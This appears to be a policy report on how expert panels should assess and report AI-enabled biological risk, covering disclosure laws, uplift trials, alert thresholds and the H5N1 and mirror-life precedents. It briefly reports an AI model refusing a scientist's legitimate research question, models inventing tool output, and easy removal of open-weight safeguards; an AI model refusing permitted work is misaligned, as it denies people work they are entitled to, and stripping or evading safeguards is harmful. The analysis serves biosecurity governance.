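Legislators have begun to require some disclosures. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, and its safety and security chapter sets deadlines.

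| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; a serious cybersecurity breach |
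| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the recipient must do | Review the report | No duty to take measures over a particular report | No automatic duty; the AI Office may investigate |

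Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one route to such harm. The Office of Emergency Services must read the reports it receives and, from 2027, send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary. It may pass a report to the federal government or another state agency. It has no duty to consult biologists, reply to the developer or investigate, so its obligation is only slightly stronger than a duty to acknowledge reports.

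The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A company that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious injury. It must then send updates until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. No recipient in the table has to forward a report to an advisory body.

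All these rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. None of Anthropic's five biological cases would clearly qualify, because the company banned the accounts and knew of no resulting injury. The contractor gap, in which filters failed for eleven months, would probably not qualify in California either, because nobody stole the model, no model deceived the company and no known harm followed. Yet experts would most want to study these events, because a government can still act on them before anyone is hurt. Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, similarly complains that a company's choice to block such work is no substitute for legal protection.

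The obvious remedy is to make developers report attempted misuse and failed safeguards as well, but a broad rule would also produce many reports about scientists doing legitimate work. If Anthropic reported every research effort of the kind it found in those 30 days, it would file more than 400 reports a year, and an emergency office without biologists could do little with them. A narrower rule might produce fewer reports by covering only accounts banned for suspected biological misuse and failures of biological safeguards that last more than a few days. An expert panel could then look for patterns across companies that no single developer can see.

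Some duties apply before anything goes wrong. California requires the largest developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies that have signed the European code must give the AI Office a full safety report by the time they put a model on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. That report is much more useful to an adviser than a notice of harm, because it includes the tests and the reasoning behind the release.

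Where no rule applies, officials can only ask companies for information. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs. According to a follow-up letter that his office later published, the company had not fully answered, including on what it had disclosed to any government body. A letter from members of Congress carries political weight, but without a subpoena the company can decide how much to disclose.

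### Models and tools outside the rules

California's law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the largest companies reach. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Evo 2, the genome model, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ and is a biological tool rather than a general-purpose one, so neither reporting system is likely to cover it. A university laboratory that released a more dangerous successor of the same size would have no duty under these rules to tell the emergency office or the AI Office, even if its own tests alarmed it. Its funder or safety committee might impose other conditions, but these would vary.

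Developers that let people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so they have no conversations to search or accounts to ban. A large company that releases weights this way may still have a legal duty to report serious incidents.

Open models and biological tools are in one way easier for advisers, because experts can download and test them without a contract or the developer's permission. The experts can then publish their methods so that others can check the results. But they cannot learn who else has downloaded a model or tool, or for what purpose. For open tools, an advisory body may therefore need a laboratory budget and computing time more than a right to see company files. It would also have to decide which of more than a thousand tools to test.

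### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the internal version contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers and analyses that are still preliminary. Test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them. Competitors could learn a lot from a description of how a company trains its models. A company that expects its internal doubts to become public may also stop writing them down.

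Confidentiality can also protect people who may have done nothing wrong. All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and the company chose not to name them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company could not "assert that they intended harm". Naming them would have meant accusing them on evidence that the company considered inconclusive.

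But the same secrecy makes disagreements hard to resolve. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, reviewed the September report before its release. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes his view that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. That is a much stronger claim than the company made. The institutions, countries and techniques are secret, so other experts cannot tell whether the evidence supports Weber's claim or only Anthropic's more cautious one.

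The company's estimates of uplift are equally hard to check. In the bird flu case, it judged that Claude had given only limited help because filters had kept the researcher from its more capable models. Anthropic (2026) says it considers how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of a user's activity. These criteria are sensible, but an outsider would need the thousands of messages in the case to repeat the judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly finds that the company's risk reports increase transparency but still rely largely on the company's own account.

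Panel members also cannot read classified information without a security clearance. A government can clear some members, and American law allows advisory committees to close meetings that deal with classified material or trade secrets. The cleared members may then reach a conclusion they cannot fully explain to their colleagues, which is awkward for a committee that must adopt its findings as a group. Relying on cleared members also favours experts who already work with the security services over those who might bring an independent view.

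Much of the argument for secrecy, however, concerns disclosure to the public, and it is weaker for a small group of experts who have promised to protect what they see. Under its own policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to say whether they agree with the redactions and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement they have with the report, without revealing that material. A government could write the same right into an advisory body's mandate, with penalties for leaks and a rule against members who work for competitors. The members could then tell a minister whether the withheld evidence supported the company's conclusion.

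## How evidence becomes a finding

The evidence on AI and biology usually includes high scores on written tests, a laboratory trial in which AI made little difference, and some striking results from specialised tools that the trial did not cover. Before sending an alert, a panel that has read all this evidence must still decide what specific claim it supports and whether that claim is serious enough to ask anyone to act.

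### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

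Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, these steps stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

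Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person does not show that AI was useless, let alone that it hindered people. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

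The partial results look better for the models. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants managed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial improvement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* highlights the AI group's lead on 16 of 17 measures. That lead is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people produced all 17 results and anyone who did well on one measure was likely to do well on the others.

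Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners, the models were those of mid-2025, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

### What the transcripts added

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It suggests that the obvious explanation for the result is incomplete. According to that explanation, the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge to follow it.

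In the DNA task, participants first chose fragments at a computer and then joined them in the laboratory. By the trial's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 finished the task, which suggested a severe problem with the laboratory work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a chance of success, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the laboratory work could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

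The models caused many of these errors. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Whether novices failed because of poor manual skill or bad advice matters a great deal for a forecast, because a new model won't improve a person's manual skill but may well give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

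The 41% is an upper estimate because people who chose the right fragments may have been more capable, in which case the others would have done worse in the lab even with perfect instructions. The DNA task was also only one task in the sequence. Still, the analysis establishes that the trial's headline result will go out of date quickly, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

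In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but "myth" is too strong when only nine of 153 people had completed the core sequence after eight weeks, even with everything they needed in the room.

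### Tests at a computer

Novices do far better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% range, from 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that the effect was real. The researchers also had scores for experts using the internet on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

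The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. A panel that looked only at a model's score would overestimate how much it could help a beginner. The overestimate might be small for a trained biologist, who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Published trials in physical laboratories have concentrated on beginners, so there is least evidence about the people who could probably make the most use of a model.

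Newer studies have similarly uneven results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (September 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent saw the records that a laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test comes from a start-up looking for partners, and each agent attempted each task only once.

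*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) examines general-purpose models operating biological tools, a combination that worries many specialists. Most models could find the right information and identify a suitable protein design tool, but they frequently failed to run it, and some invented its output. The models handled the biology better than the software environment. This should probably not reassure an advisory body much, since developers are working hard, for commercial reasons, to make their agents better at using software.

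A panel also cannot assume that safeguards will hold. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that, in tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, had capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Steph Guerra, who led the work, adds that the risk is very hard to test along the whole path from a model's answer to an attack. Evaluators test parts of that path, and someone has to judge how the parts fit together.

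### Design tools and AI-written viruses

The evidence on biological AI tools differs because researchers have mostly assessed what the tools can do without measuring what people achieve with them. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, compiled the index of 1,107 tools mentioned earlier. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) reports that 23% of the tools they examined closely, about 13 of 57, had high potential for misuse. The widely quoted figure that 61.5% of the dangerous tools are fully open therefore refers to eight tools.

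Eight is still enough to matter. Chan and colleagues note that the index also showed no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and how easily people could obtain it. A correlation should have appeared if developers had been holding back their riskier tools. In a wider survey of 375 tools, only 3% had any safeguards. A panel can use an index like this to decide which tools to examine first, but the index cannot show that anyone could cause harm with them, because its ratings describe potential that nobody has tested with users.

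The strongest demonstration of what design tools can do is a 2026 paper in *Science*, in which King and colleagues used genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Sixteen of the genomes worked in the laboratory, and a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural bacteriophage. In an accompanying commentary, excerpted in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke welcome the medical promise but argue that the governance needed to steer the ability to compose viral genomes does not yet exist.

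King and colleagues started from a small virus that biologists have studied for decades. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which the same family of models produced viable genomes only within a narrow range of known sequences. They also point out that a new sequence is not necessarily harmful: a dangerous human virus would need to replicate in people, spread between them and evade their immune systems, among other things. The experiment shows that AI can write a whole working virus of a simple kind. A panel could responsibly report that, and could add that a human pathogen would be much harder to design and that nobody knows how soon researchers will be able to do it.

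### Why careful bodies read the evidence differently

In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its committee concluded that AI-enabled biological tools could design relatively simple structures such as molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, largely because nobody had suitable data to train them on. Physically producing anything the tools designed remained a separate obstacle. The committee recommended an "if-then" approach, in which the government watches for specific developments, such as a new kind of dataset, and decides in advance how it will respond if one occurs.

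The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from about 100 experts, has a considerably more worried tone. According to the summary in *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, its biology section emphasises that a leading OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, that AI agents can now operate biological tools, and that three major developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices.

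These two reports disagree less than their tone suggests. The Academies concentrated on biological tools, while the international report covers general-purpose AI, with biology as one risk among many. The reports were also published eleven months apart, and in that time King and colleagues released the first version of their bacteriophage work. Timing can matter more than the experts' temperaments. The international report appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before Active Site's trial, so it could not take into account the largest laboratory study of the question it discussed. The virology score shows why that study matters. The University of Virginia notes present the score as evidence that AI can now supply hands-on knowledge that used to take years to acquire. METR (2026), in an organiser's account of the trial, cites the same score as the reason for running it, because nobody knew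 whether success on written questions would carry over to laboratory work.

The deeper difference concerns the burden of proof. A scientific committee normally says that an effect exists only when the evidence rules out chance, and by that standard the trial found no uplift. Someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe may instead ask whether the evidence rules out a dangerous effect, and the trial cannot rule out one as large as a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task. Both readings are correct, so if a mandate calls for "the evidence of risk" without saying which standard to apply, the experts have to choose one, and their choice may decide whether they send an alert.

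A careful finding can satisfy both kinds of reader if it separates the parts of the judgement. A hypothetical panel might report high confidence that current models help beginners with biology tasks done at a computer, moderate confidence that this help speeds up some laboratory work, and low confidence in any estimate of how many more people would finish a complete project. It could then say what further evidence would change its mind. An official who reads this knows what the experts believe and what to ask the developer for.

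### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers have had to act on the same mixed evidence because they had products to release. Their safety policies name levels of biological capability that trigger extra protection, which for now are the most concrete triggers anyone has agreed in advance.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company's policy requires |
|---|---|---|
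| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 safeguards (2025) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Filters and monitoring to block such work, and stronger protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Give similar help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections broadly comparable to those of 2025 |
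| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | Significantly help skilled and resourced teams to make novel weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes | An assessment of the added risk and an account of how the company is managing it, with much left to its discretion |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology (2025) | Give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |

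Anthropic first switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" two months later, also as a precaution. Both companies therefore accepted a lower burden of proof for a response they could manage. On the much harder question of CB-2, Anthropic relied on a handful of specialists to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace rare expertise.

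OpenAI's definition sensibly compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model could look harmless because its predecessor already offered most of the same help.

None of these thresholds obliges a government to do anything, even if a company declares that its model has reached "High". The declaration may still have legal consequences for the company, since California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. But the company writes the framework, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change how the threshold is defined. A legislature could keep the existing thresholds and attach a public duty to them, for example by requiring an advisory body to review the evidence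 within 30 days of such a declaration.

### From a probability to a response

Suppose a panel has a test for dangerous models and one model fails it. How worried should the panel be? The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models (2%) would give a malicious user dangerous uplift. A test with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless models, or 49. The panel then has 67 flagged models, of which 18, about 27%, are dangerous. Even with a test this accurate, most of the flagged models are harmless because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

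For a dangerous model to lead to an attack, somebody must want to carry one out and overcome every other obstacle. If 1% of dangerous models would lead to an attack unless somebody intervened, a flagged model with a 27% chance of being dangerous would have about a 0.27% chance of leading to harm.

Whether 0.27% is high enough depends on what the panel wants done about it. Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if it happens, q the share of that harm a response would prevent, and C the cost of the response. On average the response prevents p × q × L of harm, and it is worth making if that exceeds C. Rearranged, the rule is to respond when

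p > C / (qL)

If the loss is $100 billion and a response would prevent a fifth of it, q is 0.2 and qL is $20 billion. An inquiry that costs $50 million is then worthwhile when p is above 0.25%. A restriction on the model that costs $5 billion, mostly in lost benefits to legitimate users, is worthwhile when p is above 25%. If p is 0.27%, the panel should ask for the inquiry, which is barely worthwhile, but not for the restriction.

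The narrow margin makes the example useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

| Change to the invented example | Share of flagged models truly dangerous | Probability of harm, p | Inquiry justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 0.27% | Yes, barely |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 15% | 0.15% | No |
| Specificity is 90% | 16% | 0.16% | No |
| Specificity is 99% | 65% | 0.65% | Yes |
| A second, independent test also flags the model | 87% | 0.87% | Yes |
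| The test is perfect | 100% | 1% | Yes |

A second test makes a finding much stronger, as long as its errors are independent of the first test's. Two written exams that miss the same things would provide much less evidence than a written exam and a laboratory trial.

Even the perfect test leaves p at 1%, far below the 25% that the restriction requires. Testing alone can't justify the restriction in this example, because the remaining doubt is about what people intend to do. If an intelligence service learned that a capable group was already using the model to prepare an attack, p might rise to 40% or more, which would justify it. With a perfect test, the restriction would also pay for itself if an attack would cost more than $2.5 trillion, which is conceivable for a severe pandemic.

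The evidence needed for an alert therefore depends on the response being requested. A confidential request for a developer's test results imposes little burden and can rest on a suspicion, while an order to withdraw a widely used model needs far stronger evidence. If a mandate provides only one kind of alert and officials read it as a demand for restrictions, the experts may wait too long to ask for an inquiry. It would be better to let a panel name the response that its finding supports. The EU's panel must also satisfy a legal test before it can send a qualified alert.

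The rule has gaps. An inquiry prevents nothing unless officials act on its findings, so its q of 0.2 already includes a guess about whether they will. C also omits the cost of any later restriction. Inquiries produce information too, which may be valuable even if the model turns out to be harmless. A fuller analysis would follow each branch of the decision separately.

### False alarms

A panel that followed the rule would be wrong most of the time. If it asked for an inquiry into each of the 67 flagged models, the government would spend $3.35 billion and discover in 49 cases that there was nothing to find. The programme would still be worth its cost on average, because it would prevent an expected $3.6 billion of harm. But a finance ministry would be very unlikely to keep paying for it, because the benefit is the absence of attacks, and most likely there would have been no attacks even without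 the inquiries.

Officials who receive many alerts that come to nothing begin to treat the next one as routine, which is called alarm fatigue. BioWatch's detectors had this effect. In the formula, alarm fatigue lowers q. If fatigued officials prevent a tenth of the harm instead of a fifth, the threshold for the $50 million inquiry doubles to 0.5%, and an alert at 0.27% is no longer worth sending. Each false alarm therefore makes later alerts less valuable, including the true ones. An advisory body should consider this effect when deciding whether to send an alert, though alarm fatigue is also a convenient excuse for staying silent.

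False alarms also affect people outside government. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes how a molecular biologist asked six model configurations to research a technique for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The others answered, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek produced one of the two best reports for five cents. This was a single question, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals occur. But scientists who are refused regularly have a good reason to switch to models whose developers cannot see how people use them, so an overly strict filter may reduce the evidence of misuse available to anyone.

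A panel can limit false alarms without becoming too cautious. It can ask for a second test before it recommends anything expensive, or start with a response that is easy to reverse. It can also publish a record of its past alerts and their outcomes, so that officials judge its reliability on that record rather than on its most recent mistake.

### How weak the numbers are

Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and nobody can measure a test's sensitivity without a set of models already known to be dangerous. The probability of an attack is even harder to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used Active Site's trial to find out how experts handle such questions.

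*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were known. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the true figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, expected 40%. The forecasters came closer, at 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were too small for firm conclusions about who predicts best, but an advisory body made up entirely of virologists might want to consult skilled forecasters too.

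The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The question was about the whole world, not one model, but a threshold of 0.25% would not help a panel whose members disagreed that much about p. Some would reject the inquiry because their estimates were far below the threshold, and others would support it because theirs were at least four times the threshold. After the respondents learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2% and the gap narrowed, but by then they had also seen one another's answers, which tends to make estimates converge whether or not they are right.

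Such numbers are too weak to settle whether to send an alert, but they are more useful for finding where members disagree. Two members who argue about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree on the biological question of uplift but differ tenfold in their estimates of how many people would want to use the model, which is not a question for biologists.

Respondents to the same survey also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the others. In that scenario, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An advisory body could prepare for the next trial in a similar way, by considering possible results in advance and writing down which would lead it to ask for an inquiry. Its members would then set their standard before knowing whose model had met it.

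## Whom to warn, and how openly

Once a panel agrees on a finding, it has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. The developer of an AI model can usually correct a fault fastest, but it also has the most to lose by admitting one. A regulator can force the developer to act, if there is one. If thousands of people have already downloaded a biological AI tool, the most useful recipients may be the companies that make DNA to order, because a user still needs someone to turn a designed sequence into a molecule. If the panel's mandate names only one official to warn, the panel has to rely on that official to tell the others.

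### Private letter or public notice

A published warning can create an information hazard even if the panel leaves out the technical details. Readers may learn from it that something they had assumed impossible can be done, or that a particular safeguard doesn't work, and a skilled reader may need no more than that.

A confidential alert avoids most of the risk of informing people who mean harm, so the panel can show its evidence. But the recipient can ignore it unnoticed, and outside experts can't correct the panel's mistakes. A public alert lets other scientists check the reasoning, and journalists and legislators can press the recipient on what he has done about it. But people who mean harm can also read it, so the panel may have to remove so much that the alert is no longer convincing.

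The panel can also publish a summary and put the sensitive evidence in a confidential annex. In the summary, the panel might state that on 3 March it sent the regulator an alert about biological safeguards in a named company's model and asked for an inquiry, and that a reply is due within 30 days. The annex would contain the test results and the questions that defeated the safeguards. A journalist who has not seen the annex could still ask in April whether the regulator replied. The panel could withhold the company's name until the company has corrected the fault, though this would reduce the pressure to act.

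| Form of alert | What the recipient sees | Pressure to respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | All the evidence | Little, unless the law sets a deadline | The recipient can ignore it unnoticed |
| Public | Only what is safe to print | Considerable | It may help an attacker, or be too vague to persuade an official |
| Public summary with confidential annex | All the evidence | Considerable | If the recipient rejects the finding, the public cannot judge who is right |

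*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for research grants. A new independent review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national or laboratory security. An annual report is a reasonable way to account for grant decisions, but it would come much too late to warn of a fault in a model already on sale.

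### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Two papers submitted to journals in October 2011 reported that an altered form of H5N1 bird influenza could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus University in the Netherlands submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) notes.

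NSABB, the American biosecurity board, reviewed the papers that autumn, although its charter gave it no power to block them. In December it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before advised withholding results. In its later *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board explained that it had wanted to tell the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic while giving as little help as possible to anyone planning misuse.

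This was in effect a public summary with a confidential annex, but nobody had a way to distribute the annex. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle to cut the papers if the American government created a way to share the missing parts. Health officials in countries where the virus was circulating would have needed those parts most. In March 2012 the board was still calling for such a system and warned that many of the obstacles were legal.

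The World Health Organization held its own meeting in February. The two scientists presented unpublished data, and the group favoured publishing both papers in full. NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, attended and was reportedly "disappointed". Two groups of experts had given opposite advice within about two months. They had seen different evidence and probably gave different weight to the needs of countries with outbreaks.

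Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the American health department called NSABB back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members read the new versions, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on the virus in the field and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

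The majority thought that neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term. They expected the results to help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and they feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be holding it back. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was too poor to use the findings.

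The two sides therefore disagreed about a factual question, namely what a capable reader could do with the paper. Outsiders could not settle it because some of the evidence was classified or unpublished. But NSABB published the vote and the dissenters' reasons, so a minister or a journalist could see that a third of the board was unconvinced and why. This was more useful than a recommendation alone, and it did not reveal any methods.

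On 19 April 2012, Collins announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the advice and had told the journals. The Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, and Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted that export controls might also affect publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

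The government issued a new policy on 29 March, the day the board's meeting began. It required agencies to look for dual-use concerns in federally funded research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents while the work was under way. The board called this an important first step and asked the government to check that the policy did not slow research unduly.

### What the board could still change

By the time NSABB saw the papers, the experiments were over. Authors, editors and reviewers already knew the results, and the board could recommend only that the journals publish the papers in full, in part or not at all. An adviser consulted before the work began could have asked whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, or agreed with the scientists in advance how to handle a sensitive result. NSABB itself concluded that institutions should identify such problems early, rather than when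 "a manuscript is ready for publication".

Late advice also made the dispute worse. Cutting a finished paper denies scientists some of the credit they expect for their work and suggests that they did something wrong, although the board found that both laboratories had worked under rigorous safety conditions. The dispute also drew worldwide attention to the papers' main finding, which the board had never proposed to hide. The board's December advice therefore made sense only if the danger lay mainly in the methods.

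An advisory body asked about an open-weight AI model shortly before release would be in much the same position. By then the developer has spent the money and perhaps announced the date, and nobody can recall the weights after release. The body would have more choices if it heard about the model's biological abilities during training, when the developer could still leave some data out or plan a restricted release.

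### The warning about mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can come in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and life overwhelmingly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of molecules in the opposite form. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise it, so it could infect many species and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics would probably not work against it either. Scientists are probably at least a decade from being able to make one.

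The authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to create mirror life. None had an official mandate to issue the warning. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reported that they asked funders to commit to not supporting such work and scientists to pause it.

Concerned scientists had first discussed the danger privately in small meetings, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The authors then chose to be very open, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, so a reader could not use the report to make one soon. The authors also invited other experts to contribute arguments and evidence the authors had missed. That invitation matters because parts of the case are uncertain, including how well the immune system would cope.

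RAND makes a broader argument for openness in a 2026 report. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND considers secrecy infeasible because materials and skills are available around the world, and destabilising because rival countries may suspect one another of secret programmes. Neither this argument nor the authors' lead time helps much with a newly discovered fault in an AI model, which a reader could exploit the same day.

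Publicity was only part of the reason the warning received attention. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, recalls that scientists had written in the same journal in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". The US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. By 2024 the technology was closer, and the new authors had done a proper risk assessment. They also had a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to help organise meetings after the first headlines.

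### What governments and funders did next

Scientists responded first. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped, and that the National Academies had begun an independent investigation. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere, and an American one, supported by an NIH grant, drew more than 125 people, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

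Several American funders confirmed that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The main British public funder, UKRI, did less, adding mirror biology in October 2025 to its guidance on research that could be misused. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards stronger action by governments.

International bodies also took up the subject. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the committee is advisory and cannot bind any country. WHO published its questions and answers in February 2026 with help from its advisory group on dual-use research. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, argued in a brief that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The board also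 recommended a global forum to develop these guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

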